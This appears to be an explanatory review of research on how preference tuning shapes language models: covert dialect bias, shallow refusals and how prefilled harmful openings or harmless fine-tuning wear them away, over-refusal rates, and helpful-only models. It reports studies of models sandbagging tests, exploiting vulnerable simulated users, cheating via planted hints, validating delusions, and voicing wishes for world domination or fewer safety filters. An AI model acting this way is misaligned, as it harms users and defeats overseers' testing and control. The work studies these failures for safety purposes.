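q_tuned(x) = q_base(x) + (r(a, x) − r(s, x)) / β − c

where c comes from the rescaling and is the same for every word. If a word earns the same reward after either text, the middle term is zero. Every association then shifts by the same amount, and the words most associated with AAE before tuning are still the most associated with it afterwards.

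For example, suppose "lazy" is three times as likely as "brilliant" after the AAE text and half as likely after the standard one. Reviewers dislike "lazy" whoever it describes, so it scores four points lower. With β = 1, the odds of "lazy" against "brilliant" fall to about 1 to 18 for the AAE text and 1 to 109 for the standard one. The tuned model rarely calls anyone lazy, but the odds are still six times as high for the AAE speaker.

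When a response names race, reviewers are likely to mark down "Black people are lazy" more heavily than the same remark about white people. This fits the results on overt prejudice, in which GPT-3 linked the 1933 stereotype adjectives with "Black" more strongly than other adjectives, while GPT-3.5 linked them slightly less strongly.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Aligning to What?*, because they did the tuning themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using DPO and two other preference-tuning methods, none of which changed the overall pattern of covert associations much. With texts matched for meaning, DPO raised the scores of personality traits by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031, which is close to the uniform shift that the formula predicts. When race was named, the average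 change was −0.365 and the standard deviation 0.232, so tuning affected some traits far more than others. The covert changes were also uneven when the tweets in the two dialects had different meanings, but the formula doesn't predict a uniform shift in that case.

Their results also differ in part from the 2024 findings. Llama 3 associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAE, and neutral ones with standard English. When race was named, the traits most associated with African Americans were unfavourable on average in every model they examined, unlike in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The overt measurements are noisy, though, because they rely on the few words that name a racial group, while the dialect measurements use thousands of tweets.

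### How reward models score dialect

The middle term can also differ from zero by accident, if a reward model scores text differently because of its dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. The prompts and replies were translated into AAE with a program that applies rules of grammar and pronunciation. The reward models then picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

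All 17 reward models also gave lower scores to replies in AAE than to the same replies in standard English, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the prompt was in AAE, so training on these scores would push a chatbot to answer AAE speakers in standard English. In one example, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal above a reply containing "1234" when the text was in standard English, but the ranking reversed when the text was translated into AAE.

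The evidence is weaker for text that people wrote. On 2,365 pairs of human translations, nine of the reward models scored the AAE version higher, six scored the standard version higher, and two showed no clear difference. These texts were mostly tweets, which Mire and colleagues had to score without a prompt, so they are a poor match for the text that reward models normally score. But the automatic translations contain oddities such as "uploat" for "upload", and a reward model may be penalising text that looks like a mistake.

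Even a real penalty on replies written in AAE would not explain the covert stereotypes, because the 2024 tests measured judgements of people who write in it. A chatbot could learn never to use AAE and still suggest the same jobs to people who do. AAE speakers may not want a chatbot to use the dialect anyway. In one study that Mire and colleagues cite, participants found an AAE chatbot less trustworthy than a standard English one.

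### Newer models

Later experiments mostly confirm that tuned models judge AAE more harshly. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate each tweet in the same 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When given one tweet at a time, the models gave the AAE versions lower ratings for good traits and higher ratings for bad ones, although many of the gaps were small.

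The gaps generally grew when a model rated both versions of a tweet in the same prompt. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised differences rose by 52% on average. These are some of its side-by-side ratings:

| Trait | Standard English | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.31 | 1.83 |
| Intelligence | 2.89 | 2.30 |
| Laziness | 2.12 | 3.02 |
| Stupidity | 1.96 | 2.81 |

A model that ranks job applicants for an employer makes this kind of comparison. The prompts were about the content of the tweets, so a spelling like "nite nite" might lower the rating for articulation without implying anything about the writer. The difference in laziness ratings is harder to excuse, since both versions of a tweet have the same meaning.

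Kondapally and colleagues also found that the bias was not consistently worse when it was covert. In their overt condition, the prompt stated which dialect each tweet was in. These labels reduced the gaps for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 when tweets were presented one at a time, but increased them for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model when tweets were presented side by side. The researchers present this as contradicting the 2024 study, but it doesn't refute that study because the two use "overt" differently. Hofmann and colleagues named a race and showed no dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and showed a tweet written in it. The newer result shows that a model can recognise a dialect, or be told about it, and still judge its speakers more harshly.

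To reduce the bias, the researchers fine-tuned Llama to give each AAE tweet the ratings it had given the standard version. This training compares responses across prompts, which ordinary preference tuning does not do. When the model saw one tweet at a time, the gap shrank for about half of the traits, though the paper is inconsistent about which ones. When it saw the two versions side by side, four gaps narrowed and eight widened. The Llama results call for some caution because the original model refused about 40% of the single-tweet prompts, usually on the grounds that it shouldn't profile people.

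A much smaller test suggests that the problem also affects some commercial assistants. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave 15 pairs of sentences, one in AAE and one in standard English, to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor. It chose janitor for 14 of the AAE sentences and 8 of the standard ones. It also called the writer lazy 10 times for AAE and 3 times for standard English. Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 Mini showed little or no difference on the job question. An AI judge found less bias in all three when one model criticised an answer and another revised it.

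*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested whether chatbots treat users who state their race differently from users who only write in a dialect. The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia to complete. Qwen never refused. Gemma's estimated rate of failing to complete the sentence was 7.5 percentage points higher for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were white. Dialect alone had no such effect, and the researchers describe its use as a "dialect jailbreak" that gets past the model's safeguards.

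Their own counts suggest a less dramatic explanation, that much of the difference between the AAE prompts and those from a self-described Black user came from leaving out the self-description. Nearly 98% of the failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 were outright refusals. Gemma evaded 630 times when the user said he was Black, 116 times when the instruction was in AAE, and 95 times when it was in plain English with no personal details. So AAE did not make Gemma more compliant than plain English did. The comparison between the Black and white users still shows that stating a race can change how a model responds. That agrees with the 2024 study's basic distinction, although this experiment measured service to the user and not judgements about them.

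None of these experiments tested the largest commercial models of 2026, and most compared only tuned models with one another. They are good evidence that dialect prejudice can survive tuning, but they can't show how much of it the base models had.

### Whether "masking" is the right word

In their preprint, Hofmann and colleagues wrote that human feedback teaches models to "mask their racist attitudes". In the published version, they made the milder claim that it "obscures" racism on the surface. Both descriptions suggest that models have a single attitude, which feedback hides. But the researchers also call the covert stereotypes a "fundamentally different kind of bias" from the overt ones. If so, changing the overt stereotypes would not hide the covert ones.

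"Untouched" describes the covert bias better than "masked". The tuning did not target it, and it shows up in ordinary answers when someone varies the dialect, so it isn't suppressed. The overt stereotypes may be suppressed, but nobody has measured how much retraining would bring them back. "Masking" is a fair description of the effect on developers, who may test a tuned model only with prompts that name a race and conclude that they have solved the problem.

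Tuning may also make some hidden biases worse. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied word associations in Llama 3 70B. When asked whether "black" goes with words like "revolver" and "white" with words like "wallet", the base model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the tuned model 8.1%. When the models had to pair the words themselves, the share of biased answers rose from 64.1% in the base model to 91.4% in the tuned one. Some of that rise could be because the base model answers partly at random, which would pull its score toward 50%.

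The researchers then examined activations in the smaller 8B version. When a prompt didn't make clear whether "black" meant a race or a colour, the base model's activations fitted both meanings about equally, while the tuned model's fitted colour better. They suggest that the tuned model's safeguards depend on recognising that race is involved. Sun and colleagues count pairing a colour with "guilty" as biased because a reader could take it as a judgement about people, though it is not clearly one. To make the model more aware of race, they fine-tuned it on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms, and the share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%.

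## Refusals in open chat models: how deep they go and how they wear away

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and test for this before release, whereas nobody trained the models in the dialect studies to treat speakers of AAE fairly. Refusals are also easy to recognise, so researchers with open models can measure how little training it takes for a model to start or stop refusing.

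### A few hundred examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned two of Meta's original LLaMA base models and one Falcon model on 20,000 general instructions with answers. The resulting models mostly did what they were told. When the researchers checked 50 of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's replies to malicious instructions, 44 were unsafe. They then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 safety examples mixed in, each pairing a harmful instruction with a safe reply from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal.

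As few as 100 safety examples made replies less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 (2% to 5% of the training mix) made them much less harmful. The training adjusted only about 2 million weights, which were added to a model with nearly 7 billion. With 2,000 safety examples, scores on three benchmarks stayed within half a point of the scores without any.

The safety training also had a drawback, now usually called over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues tried 50 harmless prompts that look like harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", and the model with 2,000 safety examples gave over-cautious replies to more than half of them. They suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests like these, which would let a model do well in training just by reacting to words like "shoot" and "kill".

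The refusals also depended on the form of the request. Models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse such instructions. Even the model trained without safety examples gave fairly safe answers when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it argued for the claim when told to. It could already give safe answers, and the safety examples mostly widened the range of prompts that produced them.

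### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety tuning mainly changes how a reply begins. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The tuned versions began about 96% of their replies with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I am unable". The base versions mostly complied, unless the researchers supplied the first words of the reply. These are the shares of the base models' replies that were harmful:

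| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B, base | Gemma 7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A base model's training data contains enough refusals that the model can complete one once it has been started, so tuning only has to make the first words of a refusal likely. Two measurements suggest that tuning did little more than that. Within a harmful answer, the KL divergence between the tuned and base models was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. When Qi and colleagues supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the tuned models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer.

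The ideal solution of the RLHF objective predicts part of this. Divide a reply into a start and a rest. Once the start is fixed, the formula becomes

tuned(rest | prompt, start) ∝ reference(rest | prompt, start) × exp(r / β)

where r is the score of the whole reply. If every way of finishing a harmful start scores equally badly, the exponential is the same for all of them and cancels. The tuned model then finishes the reply exactly as the reference model would, however well the training went. That changes if reviewers give credit for a reply that starts badly and then turns back. Suppose the reference model would carry on with the harmful answer 95% of the time, and turning back scores four points higher. With β = 1, the ideal tuned model carries on only 26% of the time.

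In practice, safety training gives a model few chances to learn to refuse after it has started a harmful reply. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely starts a harmful one. If it does so once in 1,000 replies, 10,000 harmful prompts give it about ten chances. Supervised fine-tuning gives it even fewer because, as Qi and colleagues point out, people don't naturally write examples that begin with harmful help and then refuse.

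Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, based on how strongly training corrects each position. An early token affects every later one, so the weights that produce it receive corrections from the whole reply, while a late token contributes only its own error. They argue that this late signal also fades as it passes through a long context. Tuning therefore changes the beginning of a reply thoroughly but leaves more of the base model's preferences in place later. In Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the tuned and base versions fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 later.

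The same pattern could arise without any fading. Under the next-token penalty, training raises the correct token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a base model gives a refusing first word a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95, compared with only 0.1 for "cannot" if the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after "I apologize, but I". Training therefore pushes hardest on the tokens the base model was least likely to write, which in refusals are mostly at the start.

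To find what tuning had left unfinished, Bach and colleagues counted the tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the tuned model did. After a harmful start, there were about 45 at the earliest positions and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless conversations. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The counts alone prove little, because each model's probabilities add up to one, so if the two models differ at all, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability. The analysis also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, an earlier release, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with safety.

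Their next experiment is more convincing. While the tuned Llama 3.1 8B was writing, they reduced the score of each token that the base model rated higher than the tuned model did, in proportion to the difference. This exaggerated the effects of tuning. With the first four tokens of a harmful answer already supplied, the adjustment cut the rate of harmful replies from 47.5% to 0.2%, and eight of nine benchmark scores changed by little more than a point at most. Tuning had evidently made the later tokens safer, but not enough to reliably prevent harmful replies.

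A tuned model's activations can also show that a reply is harmful long after its opening, though this information normally has little effect on what the model writes next. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a test that interrupts a reply partway through, inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and reads the activations at those markers with a probe. The probe easily separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and did so better as the replies got longer. Activations at the reply's own words gave a much weaker signal.

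Changes to training can make refusals deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that introduces the training pairs in stages, measuring how strongly each suppresses unsafe text at every token position. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged version across three models. Qi and colleagues also got deeper refusals by training on replies that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal.

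### How far the superficial alignment hypothesis holds

The first-words account is similar to the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that tuning mostly teaches format and style, but it is narrower. *LIMA* (2023) introduced the hypothesis and argues that, if it is right, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model; the project used 1,000. Bianchi and colleagues' success with a few hundred safety examples fits the hypothesis well.

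*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) connects the two accounts. It finds that most of what tuning adds appears in the first positions of a reply, and that most of this is style. In one example, starting the reply with "To find" was enough to make a base model answer step by step instead of directly.

"Superficial" can mean several things, however. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) observes that some supporters point to how few examples tuning needs, others to how few weights it must change, and others to what they can achieve without training. One of these can be true without the others. The paper proposes a clearer definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs it.

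Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis by increasing the number of fine-tuning examples. Performance kept improving significantly, in line with the models' reasoning ability, and with suitable training the models became much better at using new knowledge to answer multi-step questions. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

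That objection seems right for tuning as a whole, but it is weaker for refusals. A base model may lack the skills to solve harder problems, but it can already write a refusal. Refusing may therefore be one of the behaviours that the hypothesis describes best.

### Wear from harmless training

People often fine-tune a released chat model further, for example to summarise documents or solve mathematics problems. Earlier work had found that this can weaken refusals even when the new data is harmless. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, investigated when it happens. They gave three chat models further training, then had a language model score their replies to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). These are the average scores on one set of harmful requests:

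| Further training on | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless requests | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests the model tended to refuse | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

Ordinary data did almost no damage here. The data in the second row did considerable damage, although its answers were ordinary and helpful and a moderation program flagged none of it. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama refused 1.9% of those harmless requests, down from 34.2%. Wang and colleagues explain that each such example teaches the model to answer where it would have refused, and that this can carry over to harmful requests. Openly harmful data teaches the same lesson on different requests.

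The lesson carried over only if the model was initially inclined to refuse the training requests and no simple feature set those requests apart. In four sets of data with identical answers, the model initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests, and its harm scores after training were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. Another comparison used two sets in which the model initially refused more than 90% of the requests. The requests in one set had a telltale feature, and the model apparently learned an exception for it. After training on that set, the model failed to refuse only 5% of harmful requests, compared with 69% after training on the set without such a feature. These were single training runs, and any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a failure to refuse, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact percentages.

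This result complicates efforts to reduce over-refusal. The obvious fix for a model that won't explain how to kill weeds is to train it to answer such questions, but that again trains it to answer where it would have refused. Training it at the same time to refuse harmful requests, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, should help it tell them from harmless ones.

### What different methods leave behind

The tuning method affects how often a model refuses and how it refuses internally. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tuned three base models in three ways: plain SFT, SFT on replies that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and so has no KL penalty. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of harmful requests, many of them disguised, that the model complied with, and the second is the share of harmless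 look-alikes that it refused.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Plain SFT did worst on both counts in all three models. Gemma with reasoning complied with 38.6% of a second set of disguised requests, compared with 3.4% for ORPO, though it otherwise looks close to ideal. Qwen's base model already refused a fair number of requests, as one would expect if its pretraining text included a lot of chatbot conversations.

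Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the direction in each model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The directions after SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after training with reasoning. The parts of the network involved also differed. In Llama after SFT, the most influential part was a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), which made refusal less likely. After training with reasoning, it was a block of neurons in one late layer. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several such blocks.

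These maps need some caution. ORPO used 11,179 prompts with paired replies, while the other methods used 20,000 examples. In Gemma after SFT and ORPO, the ranking of components changed considerably when the researchers resampled the prompts. Two runs of the same ORPO model also differed on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. The evidence that the method matters is much stronger than the evidence that any particular component is responsible.

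Nguyen and colleagues didn't retrain their models to see whether the refusals would last. For that, the best recent evidence is from He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, who gave models a known bad habit, trained it away and then tried to bring it back. One habit was emergent misalignment. After training on insecure code, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 29.5% of the time. The researchers suppressed this with general safety data, then trained the model on insecure code again:

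| Method of suppression | Misaligned answers after suppression | After retraining on 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.83% | 14.82% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 3.15% | 6.28% |
| The same, with practice at recovering | 1.02% | under 2% |

The first two models were hard to tell apart on ordinary prompts, but after retraining, one was misaligned more than twice as often as the other. In the third method, some training replies start partway through a saved bad answer, and the model is rewarded for recovering. Ordinary reinforcement learning rarely provides this practice, so the result is decent support for the first-words account. Even after SFT, the habit returned only about halfway to its original level, so the safety training seems to have left some lasting resistance.

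The ranking was different for the other habit. He and colleagues taught models to follow planted hints to wrong answers in exam questions, then trained them to ignore the hints. With GPT-OSS-20B, retraining on 2,000 examples brought the cheating rate back to roughly 36% for both SFT and reinforcement learning. With the smaller Qwen3 4B, SFT held up better than the recovery method after the same retraining. Reinforcement learning without SFT beforehand failed, leaving a cheating rate of 74.8%.

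The failure occurs because GRPO, the training method, scores each reply against the average of four replies to the same prompt. If all four cheat, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them. A model that cheats 95% of the time will produce four cheating replies to about 81% of prompts. A little SFT first gets the model to write some honest replies, which GRPO can then reinforce.

Further training on harmless data also affected cheating and emergent misalignment differently. After another 6,000 examples of ordinary reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cheating rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1% where SFT had suppressed it, and from 6.6% to 12.4% where reinforcement learning had. Emergent misalignment barely changed. Developers therefore can't assume that a method that lastingly suppresses one behaviour will do the same for another.

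DPO normally learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it may not make a model's habitual bad reply any rarer if that reply isn't among them. Its penalty is −log σ(m), where m is the margin by which the tuned model has come to favour the better reply in a pair. At m = 5 the penalty is only 0.007, which leaves little to learn, and a model can reach that margin while still giving its habitual bad reply as often as before. SFT has less of this problem on the prompts it covers, because raising a good reply's probability close to one leaves little room for any other reply. Reinforcement learning scores the replies the model actually writes, so it can penalize a bad habit that isn't in the data, provided the model sometimes does something better.

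### When later training rewards harm

Safety tuning can also protect a model from later training that rewards harmful behaviour. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users. Half of the users were easy to exploit. Some of these, for example, wanted to hear that it was fine to keep drinking, and gave higher ratings to replies they liked. The researchers measured how much more harmfully a model treated the exploitable users than the others.

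When models acted as therapists, larger ones exploited users much less (rank correlation −0.84). To test whether size was the reason, the researchers gave two 7-billion-parameter base models the same training. Both exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Chat models of the same size as the base models exploited them little or not at all, so the protection came from the tuning.

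Eshuijs and colleagues explain that a model trained this way learns only from replies it writes itself. Each run produced about 3,000 replies, half of them to exploitable users. If a model encourages a user's drinking once in 10,000 replies, the run will probably never contain such a reply to reward. If it does so once in 100, there will be about 15. So a tendency that is merely suppressed can stay suppressed even when training would reward it. Suppression gives no such protection against SFT on harmful examples, because the examples supply the behaviour that the model would not have produced itself.

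In two other settings the relationship with size was reversed, and larger models exploited users more when giving advice as a general chatbot (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72). In the advice setting, the model had to infer from writing style which users wanted approval. When the researchers made the chatbot a therapist, stated the users' vulnerability outright and removed the differences in style, the pattern came close to that in the original therapist setting. Larger models seem better both at heeding explicit warnings and at noticing who wants to be flattered.

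The models' behaviour before this training was a poor predictor of their behaviour after it. At the start, the Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all treated exploitable users no worse than other users. By the end, the 4-billion-parameter model exploited them more than the family's two smallest models did.

### Refusals under reasoning training

Refusals can themselves be suppressed. Chat models often become less safe after further training to reason at length. In *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, a talk about work at Peking University, Yisen Wang argues that this training "does not erase safety, it masks it". As evidence, Wang reports that a very simple change to the prompt restored some refusals, though it made the model's reasoning worse. Disabling neurons associated with reasoning also sharply reduced harmful replies, while disabling random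 neurons had no effect.

The paper behind the talk, *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), covers a medical model and four reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its method trains a small set of added weights to restore the model's internal response to harmful prompts, and needs no examples of good refusals. Wang reports that safety improved greatly, with little loss of reasoning ability and no significant rise in over-refusal.

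This is good evidence that the ability to refuse survives reasoning training, but not that it came from safety tuning. Qi and colleagues showed that base models can also refuse once something starts the refusal. DeepSeek made one of the four models, its 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama, from the base version of Llama 3.1, not the chat version. That model may never have had safety tuning to mask, and its recovered refusals could come largely from pretraining. OpenThinker 7B is a cleaner test because its developers started from a chat version of Qwen, which had already had post-training.

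## Helpful-only versions of Claude and Qwen: what remains when a model is trained not to refuse

A tester learns little about what a model can do when it refuses to answer. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry but refuses 95% of such questions, including those it can't answer. The tester will record about four correct answers, a score much like that of a model that can't answer the questions at all. Developers therefore keep helpful-only versions of their models, which they train to comply with every request, and use them to measure dangerous abilities.

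Anthropic's helpful-only models of 2022 never had harmlessness training. Other helpful-only models began as ordinary chat models that refused some requests and were later modified to comply. For the modified models, the question is whether the change removed refusal or only suppressed it.

### Testing a version that answers

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in the filters around them, which are stricter for Fable, the public version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports a test of how well a helpful-only version, with no safeguards, could run an influence campaign. This version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, because the test seems to have become too easy for strong models and the targets were simulated people.

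Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported a similar test of Claude Opus 5. The helpful-only version was far from able to run such a campaign on its own. The fully trained version refused, and presumably would have refused even if it had been able to run one.

These tests show that Anthropic doesn't take a refusal as evidence that an ability is missing. If harmlessness training erased dangerous abilities, a helpful-only score would overstate the risk from the released model. The score matters if the abilities are still there behind the refusals, or if the company can't rule that out. The tests are evidence of what Anthropic assumes about its tuning, but they don't measure what the released weights contain.

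Tests with human participants also need a compliant model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists only one such trial, by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which the consulting firm Deloitte then graded. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. With the ordinary Claude, the trial would largely have measured how often the model refused.

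*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap in dangerous ability between safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions grows with model size.

### Five models that should comply

Testers rarely examine the helpful-only models themselves. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from MATS (a training programme for AI safety researchers) and the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines five. Three are versions of Claude. The others are Jinx 32B, made from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and a version of the newer Qwen3.5 35B with its refusals disabled. The researchers gave the models harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and then tested how they behaved in other situations. A dash in the table means the researchers did not single the model out for that fault.

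| Helpful-only model | Still refuses some harmful requests | Regrets having complied | Validates delusions | Broadly misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | – | yes | occasionally |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | often | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | to some extent | – | yes | – |
| Jinx 32B | – | often | yes | often, and severely |
| Qwen3.5 35B, refusals disabled | – | – | yes | somewhat |

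If a helpful-only model still refuses some requests during safety testing, its score understates the ability the test was meant to measure, and a tester who assumes the model never refuses may not notice.

Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 would answer a harmful request in full, then often disown the answer as inappropriate if the user asked about it. Compliance seems to be as shallow in these models as refusal is in many ordinary chat models. Their responses to indirect prompts suggest that training suppressed the objection to harm without removing it. But this regret may not be left over from harmlessness training. A model could have learned it from novels and forums, where people often apologise when confronted.

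Most of the five models also kept complying when the system prompt told them to be harmless and to refuse harmful requests, although they could follow other system prompts. This doesn't fit the name "helpful-only", because a model that simply did as it was told would refuse when told to. The researchers suspect that such models have a broken refusal mechanism. The same training can therefore leave a model able to express disapproval after complying but unable, or at least very unlikely, to refuse beforehand. "Suppressed" describes the disapproval fairly well, but the loss of refusal looks more like damage, though nobody retrained the models to see how quickly refusing on instruction would come back.

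Four of the five helpful-only models supported users who expressed delusions. Refusing a request and questioning an absurd belief both involve resisting the user, and training the models not to refuse apparently also made them less likely to question such beliefs.

Alibaba also trains the Qwen models not to answer questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The version with disabled refusals answered them, but it often praised the party's position in extreme terms and played down human rights concerns. Jinx still refused some of these questions and slanted many of its answers in the same way. Both models slanted their answers more when the question was in Chinese. Refusals can therefore hide a model's biases as well as its abilities, and removing them doesn't necessarily make its answers candid.

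The researchers repeated an experiment on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The model gets simple arithmetic problems, a goal in the system prompt, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary version. The ordinary version often recognised the situation as a test and rejected it, while the helpful-only version reasoned that the assigned goal came first. The other four helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts or less. A real test of dangerous abilities would not normally give the model a reason to fail, so the result is a warning about one model in a contrived setting. Still, helpful-only models exist to test for dangerous abilities, and a model that hides its abilities is no use for that.

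### Emergent misalignment

The last column of the table refers to emergent misalignment, the general hostility that can follow training on insecure code. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* uses a broader definition, in which training on bad advice about one narrow topic makes a model "stereotypically malicious" on unrelated ones.

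OpenAI measures emergent misalignment by asking a model open-ended questions and having a second model judge what percentage of the answers are misaligned. Training on wrong answers in any one of many narrow subjects produced emergent misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. It also appeared when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward its o3-mini model for giving false information or writing vulnerable code. In those experiments, the effect was strongest in a helpful-only version of the model, which suggests that harmlessness training gives some protection.

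Jinx gave the worst answers of the five models on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used. It advised users to do dangerous or criminal things, said it wished for world domination, and sometimes hallucinated instructions to ignore human laws and values. Sonnet 4's misaligned answers were much rarer and milder. They mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions or safety filters so that it could help users better. That wish follows naturally from training to help with everything, but the researchers point out that it could be very dangerous in a highly capable model. Sonnet 4 also became more likely to express unorthodox political views.

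The developers of these five models have not published how they trained them, so the faults could have had other causes. The researchers therefore trained their own versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, and most of the same faults appeared. All three models showed some misalignment, which generally grew with training. They flattered users, largely failed to follow instructions to be harmless and, when asked, very often said they regretted their harmful answers. Haiku's misalignment was mostly subtle. It often expressed a wish for greater capabilities but only occasionally gave a shocking reply.

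For comparison, the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data. The resulting models still rarely complied with harmful requests, and none showed severe misalignment. Further training alone therefore did not cause the faults in the main experiment. The comparison covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed to them.

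The training was entirely in English, yet the models also complied with harmful requests in Chinese. The Qwen models also refused fewer politically sensitive questions in Chinese, although the harmful examples had nothing to do with censorship. Different kinds of refusal, in different languages, evidently depend on something they share.

According to the persona selection model, cheerfully helping with any crime is evidence of a malicious character, so the remedy is to give the language model a different explanation for why it complies.

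### A written character

The researchers wrote a constitution for a helpful-only model, describing a character that complies with harmful requests, can explain why such models exist and otherwise behaves well. They trained some models on conversations about the constitution, and others on both conversations and a large collection of synthetic documents based on it.

Both kinds of training reduced emergent misalignment and regret. The models refused more readily when the system prompt told them to be harmless, and the Qwen models gave less censored answers. Without that instruction, compliance with harmful requests stayed high. The faults of earlier helpful-only models therefore depend largely on how developers trained them to comply. Removing refusals doesn't make these faults unavoidable, and testers can't assume they reveal what an ordinary chat model is like underneath.

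This result could hide misalignment, because the training may have taught the models to behave badly only in certain circumstances. To check, the researchers gave the models harmful requests and then asked them questions about seeking power. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on the documents but stayed far below the level in other helpful-only models. Informal searches also found no reliable trigger. These results are reasonable evidence against an easily found trigger but only weak evidence against a rare one.

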